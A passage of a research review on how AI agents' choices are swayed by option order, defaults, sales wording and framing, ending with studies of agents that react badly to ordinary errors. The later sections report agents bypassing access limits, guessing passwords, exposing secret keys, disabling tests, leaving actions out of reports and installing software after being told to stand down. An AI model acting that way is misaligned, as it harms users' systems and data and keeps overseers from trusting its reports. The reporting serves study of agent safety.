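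For Claude Sonnet 4, the position terms alone produce the shares of 4.5% and 27% mentioned earlier. The bottom right corner has a score of 0, and exp(0) = 1. The second square of the top row has a score of 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781, and exp(1.781) ≈ 5.94. Adding the exponentials for all eight squares gives about 22.0. The corner therefore gets 1/22.0 of the choices, or 4.5%, and the top-row square gets 5.94/22.0, or 27%.

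The coefficients also put a price on position. If a seller multiplies a product's price by λ, its score with Claude Sonnet 4 falls by 1.623 × ln λ. Moving from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224. The two cancel when

λ = exp(1.224 / 1.623) ≈ 2.1

so a place in the top row makes up for slightly more than a doubling of the price. The factor is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When one product is plainly better, position can matter far less than the fitted coefficients suggest. In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight listings that were identical except that one cost 1% less. According to the coefficients, this discount should raise a product's chance of being chosen from 12.5% to about 12.7%, but Claude Sonnet 4 picked the cheaper listing 99.5% of the time, wherever it appeared. The coefficients describe choices between products that differ in many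 ways at once, with no obvious winner, so they don't show that Claude Sonnet 4 would pay double for an identical stapler in the top row. The doubling is also an extrapolation, since very few of the random price changes were that large.

### Other layouts, instructions and updates

The agents were also biased by position when the researchers gave them the same products as a plain text list instead of a screenshot. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the first item, with an implied share of 30% against 4% for the last. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Claude Sonnet 4 had avoided the first column of the grid, so the favoured position depends on the layout as well as the model.

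On the grid, the instruction to ignore position lowered Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient for the top row only from 1.250 to 1.039 and GPT-4.1's from 1.076 to 0.977, while Gemini's fell further, from 0.659 to 0.420. (The baselines differ from the table because the researchers reran the experiment in September 2025.)

Telling the agent that the user was price sensitive worked much better. Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient went from −1.740 to −5.644 and its top-row coefficient dropped to 0.602, so a place in the top row offset a price increase of only about 11%. The agent still had a position bias, but the bias rarely outweighed the clear reason it now had to choose one product over another.

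An agent's preference for certain positions can change when its model is updated, so what a user learns about it may not stay accurate for long. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash very slightly favoured the bottom row (coefficient −0.071). Google then replaced it with the official release, which favoured the top row (0.586). The official release's preference for the top row also grew significantly between August and September 2025, even though the model's name stayed the same. The other two models stayed much the same.

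### Two products in two tabs

The agents in ACES see every option at once, but *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that have to look at one product and then another. The researchers' system, ABxLab, intercepts web pages and alters them before the agent reads them. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs, could click, scroll and switch between them, and had to put one product in the cart. The researchers tested 17 models on 50 pairs of similar products, then on pairs with equal ratings, and then on those same pairs with equal prices too. They also added sales messages to some pages.

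The table gives the change in a product's chance of selection, in percentage points, when the agent viewed it first instead of second.

| | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |

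With only two products, a difference of −47.4 points means Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first about 26% of the time and the second about 74%. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first about 96% of the time, and neither ratings nor prices had a significant effect on its choices.

On the original pairs, order significantly affected only four of the 17 models. It affected 13 when the ratings matched, and the same 13 when the prices matched too. All of these except GPT-4.1 Nano leaned towards the product they viewed second. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, order mattered more as the researchers removed other reasons to choose, which fits the pattern from the multiple-choice tests.

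Thirty people who chose from the original pairs showed an order effect of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more sensitive than people, but the comparison only weakly supports this for order, because most of the models showed no significant order effect on those pairs either. People were not tested on the matched products, so it is unknown whether order would affect their choices there.

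### Why the direction matters

Not every agent favours the first option, so the models can't simply have learned that shops tend to list good products first. Gemini favoured the third column, and twelve models lean towards the second tab. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 are also hard to explain this way, because both favoured the first item in a text list but the second product in a pair of tabs. Agents may favour the second tab partly because it is the last thing they read before deciding.

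Because models favor different positions, a shop can't find one layout that is fair to all agents. For example, moving a product to the top left helps it much more with GPT-4.1 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging results over models can also hide bias, as averaging over orders can, because opposite biases cancel out. In a market with many different agents, some of the biases would cancel out in sellers' total sales, but each user's agent would still be biased.

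### Results from 2026

Some newer models still have this bias. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, each shown in both orders. Five small open models chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, regardless of prices and reviews. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to differences between the hotels, but position still affected some of them. Several Qwen3 models chose the first hotel only about 20% of the time, and Mistral-Nemo 12B chose it 81% of the time, just below the study's 85% threshold for counting a model as locked to a position.

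More capable models chose more consistently in this test. But the models used no tools and replied with a single letter. The first hotel was also always option A, so this study, unlike the one by Zheng and colleagues, cannot separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position.

The results look worse when agents choose between tools. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) examines how models choose tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. In one task, five models chose between two tools for placing an order. When only the tool or server name differed, all five chose the first tool listed in 92% to 100% of trials. A difference in how the tools accepted inputs could override this preference. In those trials, the GPT model in the study chose the tool with separate input fields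 97% of the time, and the first tool listed only 51% of the time.

*Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect for tools with identical descriptions. Two small OpenAI models chose the first tool about 86% of the time, a 72-point margin over the second. The smaller model's bias reversed when one tool had a flattering description but could not handle the request. In that case, it favoured the second position by 71 points.

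Researchers now design their experiments to control for order effects. *BiasBusters* (2025), which studies other reasons why models prefer certain tools, runs each request five times, rotating the list of five tools. The size of the effect varies a good deal with the task. The shopping agents of Buecheler and colleagues took the first option in only 56.3% of trials.

### The first offer to arrive

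In a live market, options can arrive one at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for one of the offers they receive. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each business about equally often. GPT-4.1 had shown a strong position bias in ACES, so the strength of a model's position bias can vary with the setting.

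The order in which offers arrived mattered a great deal, though. Across all the models, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. The effect was smallest for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o always took the first offer in some conditions.

Accepting the first offer may be a different failure from position bias in a list. An agent choosing among eight listed products lets their positions affect how it compares them, while an agent that accepts the first offer may never compare offers. Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible when waiting has a downside, but the simulation had no penalty for waiting for a second offer. It scored agents only on whether the offer met the customer's needs and on its price.

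### Models as judges

When a language model judges which of two answers is better, their order can affect the verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. The study measures bias as the distance from one half:

bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

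Bias scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. The researchers had predicted that three models built for reasoning would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Small models tended to be more biased, with clear exceptions such as GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 0.013 compared with 0.083 for the full GPT-5.4.

These scores understate how often order decides the verdict. Ignoring ties, let *f* be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first answer in both orders, and *s* the share in which it picks the second in both orders. In every other pair, the judge sticks with the same answer when the order is swapped, so it picks each position once. The bias is then |*f* − *s*|/2. A score of 0.083 therefore means that order decided at least 17% of the verdicts, and a score of 0.192 means at least 38%. The true share could be higher,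 because a judge that picked the first answer in both orders for 20% of pairs and the second for another 20% would score zero, even though order decided 40% of its verdicts.

Repeating the test in the same order would not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time, regardless of which answer was better. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both gave highly repeatable verdicts, with a reliability above 0.95, but had the two largest biases.

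A judge's bias also depends on what it is judging. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias score of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test, which used answers to general questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries and found 908 pairs in which its verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second, and in one it picked whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral on the same material.

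Even a judge that sees only one text can have a position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) points out that choosing a score from a written scale is a multiple-choice question whose options are the scores. When the researchers varied the order of the scores, they found significant biases across six judges and four datasets, and the pattern differed between judges.

### When does order do harm?

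An agent that favors one position on the page does its user no harm if the options are equally good, such as two identical staplers. Sellers may still care, since a product in a position that agents rarely choose could lose most of its sales even if it is as good as the others.

The order of options harms the user when it leads an agent to choose a worse one. The expected loss is the chance of that choice multiplied by the difference in value between the options. That chance often falls as the difference grows. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that LLM judges show the strongest position bias when the answers are close in quality. If that holds for agents in general, order mostly decides choices between options of similar value, where the user loses little by getting the worse one.

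Agents can miss clear differences between options. Allouah and colleagues showed them eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick that listing 29% of the time and GPT-4o 72%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. Some agents noticed the higher rating but dismissed the difference as a display error. The test does not show how many of the failures position caused, but an agent that overlooks the difference has to choose on some other basis.

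Order does the most harm to agents that barely compare the options. One of Kireyev's tasks offered a three-star hotel for $148 and a four-star hotel for $281. Either could be right for a given traveller, but if a model always takes the first option, the website's sort order alone determines whether it spends the extra $133. The tool experiment in *Advertising to Agents* is more clear-cut, because only one of the two tools could do the job. Whether the small model picked that tool depended heavily on which came first.

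## Do defaults, highlights and framing sway agents more than people?

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. For example, a website can preselect a delivery method or recommend one hotel and still let customers pick another. If agents respond to nudges about as much as people do, a user can roughly predict how a website will affect an agent's choices. If agents respond much more, a design that slightly shifts what people buy could determine what an agent buys.

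### The basket game

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, compared eight models with people in a game that psychologists had already used to study human choices. The player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. The table gives the points for each prize but hides how many of them each basket contains. The player can pay to reveal a cell, usually 2 points, as often as they like before choosing a basket. If **p** lists the points for each prize and **B**ᵢ the number of each prize in basket *i*, then

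payoff = **p** · **B**ᵢ − cost of the revealed cells

Suppose prize A is worth 19 points and prize B is worth 11. A basket with eight A prizes and four B prizes is worth 19 × 8 + 11 × 4 = 196 points. A player who revealed both cells first keeps 192. Choosing baskets at random earns about 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

The researchers tested several nudges, including these:

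- **Default.** The game offers one basket at the start, which the player can accept or decline. It is the basket with the most prizes in total, ignoring their point values.
- **Suggestion.** The game recommends a random basket at the start, or an extra basket after the player has chosen one. It also reveals the largest number in that basket for free, as in "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!"
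- **Highlight.** Revealing a cell in one randomly chosen row costs 1 point instead of 3.

People chose one basket in 88% of games when it was marked as the default and in 51% when it was not. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the default basket essentially every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about 90% of the time, which is not significantly different from people. Unless it had seen examples of human play, Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the default at the start, but it usually chose the same basket afterward.

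The gap was wider for early suggestions. People accepted them 37% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 62% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 99% (Claude 3 Haiku). Most models also accepted late suggestions more often than people did, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini accepted them much less often.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), the published version of the study, covers 14 models. When the highlighted row belonged to the most valuable prize, people began there 94% of the time. When it did not, people began there 57% of the time, GPT-4o 83% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100%. Claude 3 Haiku hardly ever began with the highlighted row, even when it was the best place to start.

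### Did following the nudge pay?

Frequently accepting the default can be a good strategy. In the 2025 results, the default raised people's average earnings from 161 points to 175. The four models that always took it earned about 180, close to the maximum. GPT-4o Mini gained the most. Without a default, it earned only 143 points, less than it would have by choosing at random, because it spent so many points revealing cells.

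Cherep and colleagues warn that such scores can hide indiscriminate compliance. An agent that accepts every default will also accept a bad one. The worry is reasonable, but the game can't confirm it because its defaults were good choices on average.

Suggestions provide better evidence of harm. In the 2025 version, people earned 172 points with early suggestions, almost the same as without them, while all eight models earned between 137 and 159 with early suggestions. Without suggestions, GPT-4o had matched people at 171, so it earned at least 12 points less with them.

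The right acceptance rate is still unclear, because each suggestion includes a free fact about the basket. If A prizes are worth 19 points each, eight of them total 152, which is more than the average basket. If they are worth 1 point each, knowing there are eight is little help in judging the basket. A good player should therefore accept some suggestions and reject others, so the fall in earnings is more informative than the acceptance rate.

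Highlighting a prize reduces the points players lose for checking its cells, so they have a reason to respond to it. Suppose the best prize is worth 16 points and players lose 3 for each cell they check, while the highlighted prize is worth 13 and they lose 1 per cell. Starting with the highlighted row seems sensible, but it is suboptimal by the study's measure because the other prize is worth more.

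### Newer models and more reasoning

The 2026 version weakens the claim that agents in general are more sensitive than people. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people on defaults or on either kind of suggestion. Smaller reasoning models did differ. GPT-5 Mini accepted 99% of defaults, and o3-mini accepted all of them.

The amount of reasoning mattered too. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time and early suggestions 64% of the time. With medium reasoning, it took the default less often than people did. But Cherep and colleagues estimate that in the default games, low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium reasoning about 100 times as much. A company that limits reasoning to save money may therefore get an agent that is easier to nudge.

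The human figures are also less reliable than they look. Both versions use human data from the same earlier study, but the estimate for late suggestions fell from 34% in the first version to 25% in the second.

These results all come from one artificial game, and most of the models tested are now old. The researchers say the results do not establish how large the effects are in every realistic setting, though the same group's ABxLab experiments suggest the effects can be large on shopping pages.

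### What is a sales message worth?

Acceptance rates have another weakness, which is that they stop at 100%. If an agent always picks the product with a particular sales message, the rate can't show whether the message barely tipped the balance or would have outweighed a large difference in price. Buecheler and colleagues get around this by raising the price until the message stops working:

1. Take two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and add a sentence to one of them.
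2. Ask the model many times which one it recommends, varying equally which product carries the sentence and which comes first.
3. Raise the price of the product with the sentence in steps, up to 26%.
4. Find the price premium at which the model chooses that product half the time.

They call this premium the sentence's price-equivalent. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the sentence at premium *g*, then

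PE = inf { *g* : *S*(*g*) ≤ ½ }

which is the smallest premium that brings the share down to one half. When the share crosses one half between two tested prices, they draw a straight line between the two results. For example, if the model picks the product 80% of the time at a 12% premium and 40% of the time at 18%, the price-equivalent is 16.5%.

The audit ran 113,472 trials on seven models, with headphones and coffee machines as the products. When headphone prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time in six conditions. These cues would look about equally strong in an ordinary test, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $28 on a $130 pair. The table shows five of these cues, plus a pair of sentences that state the same fact in two ways.

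| Sentence added to the product | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| A note that the housing has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |
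| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

Of these details, the serial number is the most obviously incidental. It determined almost every choice between equally priced products, but a price difference of about 2% cancelled its effect. Like position, such a detail works mainly as a tie-breaker.

Best-seller claims carry information, and a careful shopper might pay a little more because of them. Nobody has established how much more would be reasonable, so the 12.9% premium doesn't by itself show that GPT-4o made a mistake. The model also gave more weight to relevant claims. It would pay a 21.6% premium for a coffee machine recommended by "coffee experts", but only 1.9% for one recommended by "audio experts".

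Price-equivalents are hard to compare between models. In a simple model of choice, the price-equivalent is δ/λ, where δ is how strongly the sentence affects the choice and λ is the AI model's sensitivity to price. A high value can therefore mean that the sentence has a strong effect or that price has little effect. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the product with the strong best-seller claim at more than double the price, but when two products differed only by 10% in price, it also chose the more expensive one 44% of the time.

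The audit included no human participants, so it can't show whether these sentences would influence people less. It also used only six pairs of products in each category. The values for the stronger sentences changed by several points when the researchers reworded the request.

### The same facts in different words

The last row of the table is the clearest case, because only the presentation differs. GPT-4o accepted a price 22.3% higher for headphones with the positive version, or about $29 more on a $130 pair. Writing "25% of shoppers" as "1 in 4 shoppers" made no difference, and neither did writing a rating of 4.8 out of 5 as 9.6 out of 10. GPT-4o seems to have responded to the mention of returns rather than to a change in the numbers.

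But GPT-4o chose the positively worded product only 72% of the time at equal prices, so the 22.3% figure does not mean that the wording had an overwhelming pull. The model also became less sensitive to price. In Buecheler and colleagues' fitted curves, each extra percentage point of price lowered the log-odds of choosing the more expensive product by about 1.1 when neither product had an added sentence, but by only about 0.1 when the two framings were present. The equivalent of the 22.3% figure also varied greatly between models. It was 9.3% for Claude Haiku, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet, 1.6% for GPT-4o Mini and zero for Llama-3.3-70B.

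Framing can also change how much risk a model takes. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) adapted a well-known psychology problem about an outbreak that threatens 600 people. One option saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. A second version describes the same safe option as 400 certain deaths. The researchers tested six models on this and three other scenarios in both wordings. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time when the wording emphasised gains, but 38% of the time when it emphasised losses. The gap ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points across the models.

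Giving the models more information about the options usually reduced the gap. GPT-4.1's fell from 62 points to 4 after it read four extra pieces of information, though GPT-4o-mini's grew slightly, from 60 to 66. Most of the extra information counted against the gamble, so some of the reductions may reflect a new reason to choose the safe option. The outbreak wordings may also differ slightly in meaning, since "200 people are saved" does not state outright what happens to the other 400.

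Students who read little or none of the extra information showed a gap of 19 points, much smaller than most of the models' gaps. However, the researchers warn against comparing the sizes. The students saw different topics in the two wordings, always in the same order.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides a closer comparison, in which 20 models and 360 people chose between the same pairs of gambles. Conversational models were considerably more sensitive than people to whether the outcomes were gains or losses, while models trained for mathematical reasoning were hardly sensitive at all. However, players counted as consistent only if they reversed their choice when gains became losses, as someone maximising expected payoff would. A cautious person who took the safer option both times would count as inconsistent, so the result isn't purely about wording.

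Reasoning models also seem to be swayed by framing when they give advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models whether someone should go ahead with a medical treatment, an investment or another consequential step. Each question had two equivalent wordings, such as an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and the wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

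Answers reversed between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the positive wording to "no" under the negative one. This smaller change could still lead someone to give up on a treatment they would otherwise have looked into. Reasoning may help less here than with gambles because a reasoning model can calculate the expected value of a gamble with stated payoffs, while advice about a treatment requires a judgement about how good the odds need to be.

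### Should people be the standard?

Cherep and colleagues use human behaviour as their baseline because many applications tacitly rely on agents reacting roughly as people do. Comparing agents with people helps to test whether an agent will surprise its user, but it is a poor way to judge whether the agent chooses well. In the basket game, for example, the models that always accepted the default behaved differently from people and earned more.

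The two standards can rank models in opposite orders. Ge and colleagues compared each model's choices with those of people and with those of an imaginary player who always maximises expected payoff. The leading reasoning models matched the imaginary player closely, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, and were the least like people. Human choices correlated at only 0.14 with the imaginary player's, but the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximise expected payoff.

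The alternative is to require invariance, meaning that an agent should make the same choice whenever the relevant facts are the same. This suits the sentences about keeping and returning a product. It doesn't suit a best-seller claim or a good default, which can be useful evidence that an agent would be wrong to ignore. Invariance is also not enough by itself. Llama-3.1-8B was almost unaffected by many of the sales messages, but only because it barely compared the products and picked the first one in about 97% of the audit's trials.

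Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should remove human-like biases at all. They point out that a physician may consider the available alternatives when choosing whether to describe a treatment in terms of survival or death, so the wording gives the patient useful information. This is a fair argument for responding to the wording of a knowledgeable, well-meaning adviser, but it is much weaker on a shopping page, where the seller chooses whichever wording sells the product.

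They also argue that correcting a bias is never neutral, because someone has to decide what the corrected behaviour should be. Invariance avoids part of this problem, since it requires only that the choice stay the same under both wordings. But a developer who wanted GPT-4.1 to treat the two outbreak descriptions alike would still have to decide whether it should take the gamble. When an agent acts for someone, the answer should depend on how much risk that person is willing to accept, and the agent may have to ask them.

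## Can ordinary errors and documents lead an agent into serious harm?

An agent swayed by the order of a list usually still does something its user allowed, such as buying a stapler, so the damage is limited to a worse choice. But an agent with a command line, an email account or stored passwords can do things that nobody asked for. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents do when a simple task runs into an ordinary error. It defines an *accidental meltdown* as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to such an error, with no adversarial input. An error is a good reason to try something else, so these failures count as unintentional steering only in the wider sense.

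### Seven errors

The researchers ran agents in a container, a self-contained software environment, and gave them the same simple tasks with and without a simulated error. For the web tasks, they copied researchers' home pages into the container, intercepted the agents' web requests and returned errors. The agents could still reach the rest of the internet.

Most runs used GPT-5 with one of four agent programs (the software that connects a model to its tools): Codex, Magentic-One, Claw Code and HAL Generalist Agent. Seven other models from OpenAI, Google and xAI had fewer runs, and a small pilot tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

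Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The table covers the 1,920 runs outside the pilot.

| Error | What the user wanted | Runs with a medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit (the site refuses further requests for now) | Analysis of an online file | 91.7% |
| Protected file | One value from a file that needs administrator rights | 89.4% |
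| Missing file | A summary of a local file | 80.6% |
| Permission denied | A summary of a local file | 80.0% |
| 404 (the page does not exist) | Analysis of an online file | 69.5% |
| Incomplete page | Details from a web page | 14.4% |
| Missing software library | The result of running a script | 10.6% |

In the two cases with low rates, the agent could still give the user something despite the error. For example, when the script failed because a library was missing, the user had asked whether a certain step had run, and "no" was a complete answer. In the other five cases, the agent had nothing to give the user unless it found a way around the error. This difference may explain the gap in rates, though the researchers did not test it.

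Rewording the request made little difference, changing the rate by less than 10 percentage points for six of the seven errors.

### What counts as a meltdown?

The 65% figure depends on what the researchers counted. They sorted behaviours into 13 categories, including searching unrelated files, making false claims, contacting strangers, bypassing access limits and disclosing private information. Language models proposed the categories based on GPT-5's runs, and human experts revised them. GPT-5.4 mini then labelled each run, rated the severity of each behaviour and recorded whether the agent had planned it, attempted it or succeeded.

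The same grader labelled 406 error-free runs in which the agent had completed its task. It found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity, a rate of about 0.25%. This shows that the grader doesn't flag ordinary work and that the errors triggered the behaviour. But an agent that completes its task without trouble has no reason to do anything questionable, so these runs can't show whether the grader is too harsh on agents that are stuck.

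Human checks are more informative. On a sample of 260 behaviours, the experts and the grader agreed on the kind of behaviour in 96.5% of cases and on its severity in 89.2%. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, regraded 150 runs that the first grader had marked as meltdowns and agreed on 82% of them. If the same held for the whole set, the 65% would fall to about 53%, although Gemini might also have found meltdowns that the first grader missed.

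High agreement shows that the grader applied the rules consistently, but the rules are strict. A plan or a blocked attempt can count as medium severity, and so can giving the user a specific command that loosens a file's permissions. Any attempt to use administrator rights counts as at least medium. In the 72 runs with the protected file, the user had asked for a value in that file and administrator commands worked without a password. GPT-5 tried to use administrator rights in 44 of them. Some users who set up a computer to allow administrator commands without a password would want the agent to use those rights.

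Other behaviour in the same scenario is much harder to defend. After GPT-5.4 failed to open the protected file, it searched the computer's logs and settings, then printed all the environment variables (values that running programs can read). These included the answer and the researchers' secret key for OpenAI's service. The 65% figure includes both this run and a polite suggestion to change a file's permissions, so it is not a rate of serious harm.

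### What the user hears about it

Agents left about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final reports. Some of these were only plans, but agents also left out 41% of the behaviours they successfully carried out. In the pilot, Claude Opus 4.8 did better, omitting 32%.

Public reports of damage to users' files show a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that, among reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in another 11%. These reports mix accidents with deliberate exploits, and they exclude damage that nobody noticed.

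Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and found meltdowns at every level, with no reduction at higher effort. At higher effort, it generally made more attempts to gain administrator rights, get around remote access limits and weaken connection security. In Cherep and colleagues' basket game, however, more reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to accept a default. A plausible explanation is that extra reasoning helps an agent compare options, but also helps a blocked agent think of ways around the block.

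### The missing text file

One of the most serious outcomes came from a trial run while the researchers were setting up the study. They asked a GPT-5.2 agent in Magentic-One to open a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website, and the agent received a simulated 404 error. It then did the following:

1. It wrote a script to guess variants of the address and collect information about the site's structure.
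2. It looked for the file with search engines, which temporarily blocked it, and in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.
3. It found the researcher's account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and wrote a script to download every text file there.
4. It read all of them. One contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon.

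OpenAI's service flagged and blocked the account and notified its billing contact. The matter escalated until university administrators and campus security became involved.

The outcome was partly bad luck, because few people's public files contain questions about bioweapons. But the agent opened that file only because it had decided to read everything the researcher had posted instead of telling the user that the address returned a 404.

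### Do agents know when they are stuck?

An agent might keep going because it has not yet found out that the task is blocked. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 102 software repair tasks by adding obstacles such as a read-only folder or an unavailable software package. For each obstacle that would not clear by itself, they defined in advance what an agent had to observe before it had enough evidence that the task was blocked. If the source folder was read-only, for example, the agent had to have an edit refused and also either check who owned the file or fail to change its permissions.

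Eight models completed 19,371 runs, each with a limit of 80 steps. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents gathered enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, but about a third of the runs continued until they hit a limit. Some agents guessed administrator passwords, read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence.

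That last result is less striking than it sounds, because agents had sufficient evidence after about 7.5 steps on average, with most of the run still ahead. It shows that the agents had the relevant information, but not that they had drawn the right conclusion from it.

Unsafe requests after that point appeared in only 3.89% of runs, far below the 65% in the meltdown study. Chen and colleagues counted only five kinds of request, all plainly improper, and used different tasks. When they gave agents a tool for asking a human for help, the rate fell to 0.68%. So part of the problem seems to be that agents do not treat stopping as an acceptable way to end a task.

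### A forwarded article

Documents can also precede serious failures. Cuadros and Maiga analyse an incident in a university epidemiology laboratory that used six agents. The main agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and had unrestricted command-line access. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. The main agent's instructions told it to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking", and no rule covered software installation.

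The logs give this sequence, counted from the moment the laboratory's head forwarded the article, a social media thread about a tool for developers.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 hours before | The head of the laboratory shared a thread about the same tool. The main agent recommended "immediate installation", the reviewing agent objected, and the head agreed to wait. The reviewing agent sent a message to stand down, which the main agent acknowledged. |
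| 0 minutes | The head forwarded the article for discussion. |
| 0 to 2 minutes | The head asked for any insights from the day. The agent called the laboratory's systems "brittle" and presented the tool as the solution. |
| 2 to 3 minutes | The head replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered in Spanish that it would install the tool "with your approval", and ran the first command in the same turn. |
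| 3 minutes | The installer asked for confirmation, which the agent could not give, and the command aborted. |
| 4 minutes | The agent ran the command again with an option that skips the confirmation. This installed 107 components and overwrote the registry that listed the laboratory's own 17. |
| 6 to 7 minutes | The tool's login command failed because the computer could not find the program. The agent installed it for the whole machine. |
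| 9 to 10 minutes | The login failed again because it needed more software. The agent tried to install this as an administrator, and the system refused. |
| 12 minutes | The head asked what it was installing and told it to stop, which it did. |

The reviewing agent found and removed the machine-wide program the next day, but it missed the 107 components and the damaged registry. A full review three days after the incident found both, and the laboratory repaired them. The main agent had told the reviewing agent that an installation had failed because some software was missing, but not that the installation was unauthorised.

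### Did the article cause it?

Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the article made the general instruction to be resourceful more prominent, until it outweighed the specific order to stand down. The timing fits this explanation, and so does the way the agent presented the tool as the answer to the laboratory's problems. In a later interview, the agent also said the article had persuaded it.

None of this shows that the article caused the installation. The agent had already recommended installing the tool six hours earlier. That recommendation also followed an enthusiastic thread, so perhaps such threads influenced the agent twice, or it would have recommended the tool after any mention of it. The word "continué" came straight after the agent had proposed the tool as a solution, so an agent could have read it as approval even if the article had been dull. The laboratory's systems had also really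 failed that day, which gave the agent another reason to look for a fix.

The agent's explanation adds little, because the agent had described the event as a technical failure before the head's questions led it to a different account. Cuadros, who built the system and took part in the incident, also had a personal stake in how it was interpreted, though the timeline is based mainly on logs.

The logs contain no similar incident in the previous two weeks. But if such incidents happened at random about once a month, there would still be a 60% chance of two weeks passing without one. The paper says that the case cannot show whether the article caused the behaviour or merely coincided with it.

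Even if the article prompted the first command, it would not explain the agent's later actions. The agent skipped a confirmation after the installer asked for one, installed a program for the whole machine after a command failed, and tried to act as an administrator after another failure. Agents in the meltdown study responded to errors in a similar way.

### What a replication would vary

A controlled replication would restore copies of the agent and its files to their state just before the article arrived, then run the next few minutes many times. Cuadros and Maiga call for an experiment that varies the content and holds everything else constant. The other suspected causes should vary too:

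- **The article.** Some runs would use the original, others a plain version with the same facts, a bare mention of the tool's name, or an article about something else.
- **The earlier recommendation.** The agent's history would either include its advice to install the tool or leave it out.
- **The stand-down.** The message would be present or absent.
- **The instructions.** Some runs would omit the line about being resourceful.
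- **The reply.** The head would say "continué", "tell me more, but don't install anything", or nothing.

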